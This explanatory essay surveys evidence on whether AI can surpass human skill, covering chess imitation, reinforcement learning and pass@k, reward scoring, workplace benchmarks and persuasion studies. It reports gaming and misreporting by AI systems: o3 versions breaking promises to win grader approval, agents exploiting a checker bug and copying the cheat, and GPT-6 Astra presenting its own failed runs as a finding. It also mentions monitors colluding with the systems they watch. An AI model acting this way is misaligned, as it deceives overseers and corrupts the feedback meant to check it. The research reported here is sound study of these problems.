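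Another route is to add search to a model trained on human games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a chess program that learned from 91 million human games to predict the next move, how long the player would think, and who would win. Allie uses these predictions to explore possible continuations before it moves. With search, it was an even match for opponents rated about 2500 on Lichess, while versions without search were much less well matched to them. Search allowed Allie to choose moves other than the ones people would most often play, even though all its knowledge of chess came from people.

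### Could a vote pass the best players?

The theorem does not limit a model to human level. If the twenty best players in the world made different mistakes, a model that always chose the move most of them favour would beat each of them, and would be superhuman at chess. None of these experiments comes close to that. The successful *Transcendence* models were trained on games by weak amateurs and reached only an average player's level.

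Li and Jiang's larger model, with 120 million weights, is the strongest of those that imitate people without search. It reached a rating of 2570 in very fast games on Lichess, which puts it in the top 1% of players there. But its training data included games by players rated up to about 2800, so it did not surpass the best players it learned from. Li and Jiang also wanted it to play like a person rather than as well as possible, so its rating isn't a fair test of how strong a player imitation can produce.

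The same model gives some evidence that mistakes are shared. It blundered 49.2% of the time in positions where a person had blundered, losing the equivalent of more than a pawn, compared with 6.6% elsewhere. Some of this difference must be because certain positions are hard for anyone, and the model's bad move may not have been the same as the person's. Still, the errors are far from independent, and a vote is most effective when errors are independent.

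Training a model on the best players' games would be difficult for other reasons too. These players have played far fewer games than amateurs, and after about the sixteenth move most positions occur only once in the data, so the model has to infer what other experts would have played. A vote also rejects rare insights. If one champion in twenty would find a brilliant move and the other nineteen prefer an ordinary one, the ordinary move wins. If no champion would ever consider the brilliant move, a model that imitates them perfectly gives it a probability of zero. Zhang and colleagues similarly say of their own result that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions human experts could not devise.

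### Learning from a superhuman teacher

A model can avoid the limits of human teachers by imitating a stronger player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 as the teacher. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 0.05 seconds on each. A transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict these estimates from the resulting 15.3 billion examples. It plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best, without looking further ahead.

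The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The program did use Stockfish as a check when several moves all seemed certain to win, to keep it from wandering without finishing the game.

The transformer still played worse than its teacher, Stockfish. Against other programs on Lichess, it had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish with the same thinking time per move had 2713. With that difference, the transformer's expected score against Stockfish is about 0.08 points per game. Its rating of 2895 comes from the separate pool of human players, so it can't be compared with Stockfish's 2713. Ruoss and colleagues think this method is unlikely to significantly outperform the teacher. In their tournament, a network from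 the engine Lc0, which learned by playing against itself, did better than the transformer when neither used search, although the two networks differed in design as well as training.

Queen, a language model from Princeton, gets its chess knowledge more directly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a general language model with three billion weights to a chess network from Lc0, so that the language model could use what the network had computed about a position. They trained the connections on simple questions, such as which pieces could give check, and then trained the combined model on several thousand explanations of good moves, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. After this stage, Queen's rating was 1782.

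Seven rounds of further training raised it to 2697. In each round:

1. Queen suggested three moves for a position and analysed what would follow each. If Stockfish judged all three to be mistakes, the program replaced the worst with Stockfish's choice.
2. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
3. The program kept the new explanation for training only if Stockfish preferred its line of play to the one Queen had first proposed.

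The final rating is close to the median grandmaster's rating on Lichess (2730) and well above those of GPT-5.6 Sol (2071) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201). It is based on only 32 games, four against each of eight opponents.

When the researchers replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the language model's rating was 514. They measured this before the seven rounds, so it should be compared with 1782 rather than 2697. The version without the network lost all 32 of its games, so its rating is very low but not a real estimate of its strength. A version that kept the network but skipped the simple questions did equally badly, so the language model needed both the network's knowledge and training in how to use it.

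The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to matter less. A variant trained on text generated from Stockfish's analysis started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, while Queen had reached 2346 at the same stage. Both versions relied on engines that were already far stronger than people. Bhaskar and colleagues propose using the same method in robotics and computer use, where developers may be able to train an expert network first. In law or historical research, there is no superhuman expert to connect to a language model, so the model would have to get its better-than-human answers from somewhere else.

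## Experiments with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

To learn chess, the language model Queen needed evaluations from chess engines far stronger than any person. Developers don't need such an expert for tasks with checkable answers, because a program can grade an answer even if it can't find one itself. Reinforcement learning on these tasks is therefore an obvious way to try to make language models surpass the people they learned from.

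### Learning from marked answers

The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
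3. The program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is called the answer's advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

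If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, see this as the main weakness of the standard method. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get all 16 answers in a group wrong about 85% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that figure rises to more than 99.8%. The model therefore learns least from the problems just beyond its reach, which are the ones it would most benefit from learning to solve.

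### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability or only makes the base model's rare successes common. They usually test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's probability of solving a problem on each attempt is *p* = 0.01, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, but only a 2.5% chance if *p* = 0.0001.

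Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the first much easier for the model but leaves it unable to solve the second, however many attempts it gets.

| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
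| Trained | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But if training had added ability without removing any, the trained model would also be ahead at 128 attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts can produce right answers by accident. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times gives about a 64% chance of hitting the right one.

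### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. It compares trained models with their base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family and with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9% with 128 attempts.

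Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, so luck doesn't seem to explain its correct answers. On a competition test, the trained model could solve almost no problems that the base model couldn't. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. If this held everywhere, reinforcement learning could make a model more dependable but could not take it beyond what it had already picked up from human text.

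Some newer results agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the share of problems that Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but before training it could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the same study found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

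Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether such reversals could be statistical noise. The test required a trained model to be clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Only one of nine public models passed, and only narrowly. It was one of the four models that Yue and colleagues had used. But failing the test is weak evidence that there was no reversal. For one model, the test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

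The limit on answer length also distorts the comparison. Untrained models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that reaches the limit counts as wrong. Using the same model and problems, Chen Yang found no reversal at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

A cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model at between about 11 and 63 attempts, while two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss up to 128 attempts. The reversal that Yue and colleagues described therefore happens in some models but not others.

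The losses came from a few problems, and on average training made hard problems easier. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On 2–3% of the problems that the starting models could solve, the trained models kept repeating one wrong answer. Giving a model up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to continue from usually didn't help.

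*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) examined how much 20 trained models improved at one attempt over their starting models, which could already reason at length. It split each gain into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. Solving such problems never added more than 2.1 points. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that their starting models had not, but only 3.5% of these successes held up when Shan Yang resampled or read the answers. A model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves, so this test could count successes as new too easily, which makes the small gains stronger evidence that training added little new ability.

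### Abilities the base model did not show

Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite for ProRL, a model they trained for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL learned to solve puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, on which its base model did poorly. But ProRL is one of the two small models that fell behind in Chen Yang's cleaner test. On competition mathematics, it gained 11 points with one attempt and lost 2 with 128. The same training may therefore widen the range of unfamiliar puzzles a model can solve while slightly narrowing the range of familiar mathematics problems it can solve.

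Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in one model. After they trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, its pass@1024 fell on most of the mathematics tests but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that wasn't in the training data.

They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search. The base model may also use such strategies, but rarely. A strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers about 44% of the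 time. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can raise pass@k just by making rare strategies more common.

The strongest evidence for new ability comes from tasks that researchers invented so that no model could have been pretrained on them. Sun and colleagues turned Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots, into a small programming language with new problems. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, failed every problem in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training failed too, because every group of answers scored zero.

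Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, still solving almost no problems completely. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built both the task and the model's pretraining data, so they could inspect every step. The task was to reduce a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these. The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write.

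The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, which had 16 problems each, in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, a model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them on new problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Some of the model's shortcuts also worked on a kind of simplification that training had never required.

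Another option when every attempt in a group fails is to show the model a few worked solutions. Cai and colleagues found the limits of a model's ability by giving it 256 attempts at each problem, had it imitate a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near those limits, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of this gain came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had also found that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

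Most of these results are compatible. Reinforcement learning needs a first success to reinforce, and on familiar mathematics the base model usually produces one. Where it doesn't, partial credit, easier problems or a few examples can help the model reach a first success, and it can then develop procedures it almost never produced before.

A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so the base model already contained these procedures in a weak sense. In the same sense, a program that plays random chess moves contains grandmaster games. With 30 legal moves at each turn, it would play a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^59 games. AlphaZero started from play little better than random and still became superhuman. How far training can improve a model therefore depends on whether it can find the rare successes with a practical amount of compute.

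These experiments don't settle what the largest training runs can do, because they used models with at most 32 billion weights, and Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps. The proofs that leading developers' models have found are better evidence of what such systems can do, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with pretraining, tools and search.

### More computation per answer

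A model can use extra computation to reason for longer. Before training, Shan Yang's models finished only 12–65% of their physics answers within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but 82–93% within 16,000. On a set of problems where the trained models had done better at the tightest limit, the trained models scored 68% at 4,000 tokens and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models' score rose to 80% at 64,000 tokens. So part of the benefit of training is that models finish sooner, and a user can get much the same result by allowing a longer answer.

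Instead of training a model further, one can let it make more attempts at each problem. Before its training, Qwen3-14B solved 3.8% of the BoxNet puzzles with one attempt and 34% with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found that an untrained model given 256 attempts beat all of its trained versions given one attempt by more than 40 points. Using this advantage requires a way to recognise the right answer among the 256.

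Extra attempts also bring diminishing returns. Abdulsalam and colleagues' pretrained model solved 11% of its test problems within 64 attempts and 17.5% within 1,024, so sixteen times the computation added about six percentage points. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, as Chen Yang's model did on some problems, neither more attempts nor a majority vote will help. Genewein and colleagues conclude that today's models have fairly limited room to improve in this way, and that test-time compute alone would not turn an AGI into an ASI.

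Extra computation could have a more lasting effect if developers trained the next model on the improved answers. AlphaZero improved similarly by learning from the results of its own search. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the answers models write for millions of users, once improved by further computation, could supply training data just beyond a model's current ability. They also cite evidence that repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output stalls or even reverses progress.

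Training a model to imitate only its own correct answers has limits. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained one version of their model this way. It improved faster at first than the version trained with reinforcement learning, then levelled off. A correct answer can include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and the model learns to imitate that step too.

GRPO can avoid this because it also trains on wrong answers. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. An invalid shortcut that appears in two right answers and three wrong ones then has a total advantage of 2 − 3 = −1, so training makes it less likely. A model that imitated only the four right answers would learn to use the shortcut half the time.

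### From checkable tasks to other work

The comparison with chess does not settle whether skill gained on tasks a program can check carries over to tasks it can't. Experiments so far give mixed results even between checkable tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every other task.

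Cheng and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which training changes how often a language model chooses each strategy. Suppose that before training, a language model uses strategy A 60% of the time on a new kind of task, B 30% and C 10%. Training on mathematics then eliminates C and increases A and B in the same proportion, so the model uses A 67% of the time and B 33%. If A always works on the new task and the others never do, the success rate rises from 60% to 67%. If C is the one that always works, the success rate falls from 10% to zero. The effect of training therefore depends on which strategies the new task needs, and this can't be inferred from success in mathematics.

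The results for physics are more encouraging. All sixteen models in Shan Yang's study that had enough room to finish their answers became more reliable at physics, by about 3 points on average. Nearly all of them had been trained mainly on mathematics, where problems rarely require deciding which principle applies before calculating, as physics problems do.

Sun and colleagues tested how well models can apply a programming skill to new programming problems. The models wrote programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After training separately on rotating containers and rotating objects, they could often handle both at once. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution, for example when special starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly.

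All these tests have definite answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise have marked so many attempts. They therefore provide no direct evidence about legal strategy, management or historical writing. The same methods may still help in those fields, since lawyers and historians also have to break up problems, notice contradictions and abandon bad ideas. But some strategies, such as trying every case until one passes the test, are useless where there is no test. If training leads a model to rely mainly on such strategies, it could make the model worse at judging ambiguous situations.

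### Scoring work beyond the graders' ability

To train models directly on work that no program can mark, developers would need another source of rewards. *SARL* (2026) calls the current dependence on tasks with objective answers a "bottleneck of verifiability". People or other models can grade the work, but a superhuman system would sometimes produce answers that its graders could not have produced and may not recognise as good.

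To keep improving, AI systems need feedback that is fast, detailed, relevant to general ability, and still accurate above the human level. Nobody knows how to provide such feedback, a difficulty Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. They think it could seriously slow progress, and that systems improving themselves without good feedback could stall or get worse.

When the grader makes mistakes, the advantage formula can favor the wrong answers. Suppose a model writes eight legal memos. One contains a correct argument that no lawyer has thought of, and two are polished but mistaken. If the grader approves only the two polished memos, each of them gets an advantage of 1.73, and the other six, including the one with the new argument, each get −0.58. Training then makes the new argument less likely, and more computation speeds this up.

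The problem is less serious when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as with formal proofs. It is worst when a grader would need the skill the system is supposed to learn, or when the result takes years to appear.

Training can also teach a model to aim at the grader's approval instead of the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that did not include safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

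More varied training problems may not fix this. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same score as one that does what its developers want, so training doesn't favor the second. Højmark and colleagues propose measuring the tendency throughout training while researchers look for ways to reduce it.

Even an exact checker may have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. The experimenters think the experiment would have worked if the agents could have penalised cheats or called in a person. AI monitors like these would also have to avoid being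 persuaded by the systems they watch or colluding with them.

Several other remedies try to improve the scoring. Contests can rank systems without a superhuman judge, as when chess engines play each other. One AI system could also set problems for another to solve. Contests work well when the rules determine who won, but in a contest between legal arguments, somebody still has to decide which argument is better.

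Another approach is to divide a large task into parts small enough for people, or weaker models, to check. Genewein and colleagues cite iterated amplification, a version of this idea by Paul Christiano and others. The approach depends on the task dividing into parts that can be judged separately. For example, a reader could approve every paragraph of a business plan and still miss that the plan as a whole makes no sense.

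Developers could also reward models for real-world results. Genewein and colleagues suggest open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but note that the feedback would be sparse and slow. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) propose using independently verifiable commercial results, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They point out that a six-step purchase, with a 90% success rate at each step, succeeds only 53% of the time, so the environment has to be reliable before its results reveal much about the agent. A shipment can show within days whether an agent chose a good supplier, but the effects of a housing policy take much longer to judge.

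## Tests of current models against people

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning used small models and tasks with definite answers. To compare finished systems with people, researchers have to give the systems work that people do and judge it by a human standard. The same few models do very well on some of these tests and badly on others.

### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested whether models could replace its own staff. In an early attempt by Epoch researcher Anson Ho, the models failed every task. By October 2026 Epoch had a larger test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It has 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's regular work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models were each given about the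 same background information as a new employee, plus their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the models' results with a rubric of things it would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

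The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

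Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Progress can also be sudden when every requirement must be met. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.97, it will meet them all 54% of the time. Epoch has already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first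 try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Eleven tasks at one small organisation are a narrow sample of office work. The conditions were also harsher in one respect than those a new employee faces, because a manager normally comments on a first draft and lets the employee fix it. But feedback might not have fixed the worrying mistake about the answer limit, since a manager who trusted the write-up would have had no reason to object to it.

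### Freelance projects and professional exams

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that clients have already paid freelancers to do, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the system's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the system's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out about eight months earlier.

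According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' post, the index contains 240 projects, so the best result rose from 6 projects to 38. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the researchers also improved the surrounding software. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, each system could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Most projects still failed, including all three Fable 5 examples that the Center chose to show.

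The human level on this index is probably below 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, the evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's work. Nobody has published a rate for such a freelancer, so it is hard to tell how far 15.8% is from the human level.

Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more occupations but uses no human judges. Its creators turned projects that experts had completed into objectively graded tasks, according to an announcement quoted in *AI #172* (2026), an AI newsletter. The test has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. The College Fix, a student news site, reports that every leading agent in the initial tests, including Fable 5, failed all the tasks in the hardest tier.

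The Berkeley test's objective grading makes its results easier to reproduce, but limits it to work that fixed rules can grade. Epoch's rubric, by contrast, could penalise a graph for being cluttered. The Berkeley test is a better measure of reliability over long tasks, while Epoch's is a better measure of taste and judgement. Cost is less of an obstacle in either case. Fable 5 averaged about $15.70 per task on the Berkeley test, and GPT-5.5 performed about as well for $3.80.

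### Games that start without instructions

Professional tasks often resemble something in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests whether a player can work out something unfamiliar. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid. *Schema* (2026) explains that players have to discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The organisers publish only 25 games and withhold 110 to keep them unfamiliar.

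The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a human baseline took *h* actions to finish a level and the AI system took *a*, the score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives an example in which a person finishes in 10 actions. A system that takes 100 actions scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The human baseline is a middling result among people playing for the first time. A system that beats it can score up to 115% on a level.

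*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a July 2025 preview of a game-based test, the best AI system scored 12.58%, while more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games and mostly succeeded. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that it scored 99.9%. The preview used an earlier and smaller set of games, but no plausible difference in difficulty would account for such a large increase.

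According to MindStudio, a software company, OpenAI also ran the model with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran without one. The adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but it makes the comparison with older models less fair. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, described the result as a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

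*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring counts only moves in the game. A system can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. A score near 100% therefore means that a system needs about as few moves as an ordinary beginner. It doesn't mean that the system thinks as quickly as a beginner or plays as well as someone who has practised.

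Mantell and Stewart compared models with expert players at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. They report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is almost ten years old, so the models could have learned a lot about it from their training text. Mantell and Stewart therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At its hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35% of runs, while top players win about 95%.

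Experts get that good through practice, and another game-based benchmark, EBR-bench, tests whether models do too. Models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, with the chance to learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July found little evidence that they improved. Working out a new puzzle within one session and getting better over many sessions are evidently different abilities, and a new employee relies on the second. The result supports the objection that today's models don't learn on the job, although it predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

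### Changing people's minds

No program can check whether an argument will persuade someone, so persuasion is a test of whether models can surpass people at tasks that cannot be marked automatically. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

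The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had hours of live practice, and could earn £1,000 bonuses, but AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In a follow-up, the experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said at key moments, but they lost again.

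The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts matched it. So the system may not have understood its audience any better than a champion debater does. The source of its advantage hardly matters to someone arguing with it online, where real systems don't have these limits, but it could matter in a spoken debate, where everyone gets the same amount of time.

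This is among the best evidence that models can outperform skilled people at work no program can grade. But researchers can quickly check whether persuasion succeeded by asking people what they think before and after, and most such work has no check that quick. An argument can also persuade people without being sound. If people grade a model's work, a very persuasive model may get good grades for bad work, which makes superhuman answers even harder to score.

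### Why chess ratings for language models disagree

The chess ratings of general language models vary enormously between tests, even though chess should be an easy case, since the models have read far more about it than any player. *ChessBench (2026)*, an essay with the byline of the chatbot Claude, discusses a public leaderboard of the same name. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led that leaderboard in July 2026 with a rating of 1149, which is below that of an average tournament player. The same model had a rating of 2201 in the study that introduced the chess model Queen.

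OpenAI's o3 shows a similar gap. It isn't among ChessBench's five highest-rated models, the fifth of which is rated 1015. A year earlier, o3 won a contest among language models on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science competitions. The organisers estimated its rating at 1686 on a human scale, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. If both figures were on the same scale, o3 as rated in the Kaggle contest should score about 98 points out of 100 against o3 as rated by ChessBench.

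The ratings of 1149 and 2201 are not on the same scale, just as human and engine ratings are not. Illegal moves explain another part of the gap. ChessBench multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If it would otherwise score 90% against some opponent, forfeiting 19% of its games would lower its score to about 73%, a drop of roughly 210 rating points. That is a large drop, but much smaller than the 1,052-point gap between the two ratings.

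How a test presents the game can matter just as much. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continued text rather than chatting, by giving it each game as a list of moves in the format of game records on the internet. It played well and made no illegal move in at least a few thousand attempts. Carlini then gave it chess puzzles in two forms, with the same position but different earlier moves. The model solved only about half as many when the earlier moves were absurd. Either those moves made it track the pieces less accurately, or they resembled beginners' play and it predicted a beginner's next move.

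The ChessBench essay argues that language models play chess badly because they lose track of the board. Its main evidence is a test in which a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without help and 73% of the time with a list of the legal moves. But losing track of the board can't be the whole explanation, because the model still failed to make a legal move 27% of the time when it only had to copy one from the list. Carlini's result also counts against the essay's conclusion that the architecture is at fault, because an older language model of the same general kind avoided illegal moves.

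*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also found poor results when it tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates players rated about 1100, and some lost to a program that chose its moves at random. Maia plays better than the people it imitates, so losing to it doesn't necessarily mean a model plays worse than they do, but losing to random moves shows very weak play. After Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chess, it came close to much larger reasoning models, so a modest amount of the right training can make up for a large difference in size.

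All these ratings are for models that have to choose their own moves. A sensible employee whose job was to win at chess would install Stockfish and copy its moves, and an agent that could do this would beat every human player. The ChessBench ratings also predate GPT-6 Astra, whose results at Slay the Spire suggest that newer models may be better at long games.

### Measuring an uneven profile

Language models have uneven abilities, which researchers often call "jagged", so a few of a model's abilities are not a reliable guide to the rest. People's abilities tend to go together, so employers can infer a lot about a person from a few of them. For example, a person who can outargue a champion debater or prove new theorems can usually also learn not to move a bishop through a pawn.

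*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks (2026)* measures the unevenness by estimating abilities in eight groups from a large set of test questions. A question may require several abilities, and the statistical model assumes that a system's success depends most on the weakest ability required. The strongest abilities included knowledge of facts, language and social cognition, while the weakest included planning actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight).

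This pattern fits the other tests fairly well. Persuasion relies on knowledge, language and social understanding, while chess without a visible board requires planning and remembering where the pieces are. The systems also had broadly similar profiles of strengths and weaknesses, though some were better overall. That suggests the unevenness comes from something the developers have in common, such as training on human text, rather than from one company's choices. However, the best systems in the study were Gemini 3 models, and newer models may have a different profile.

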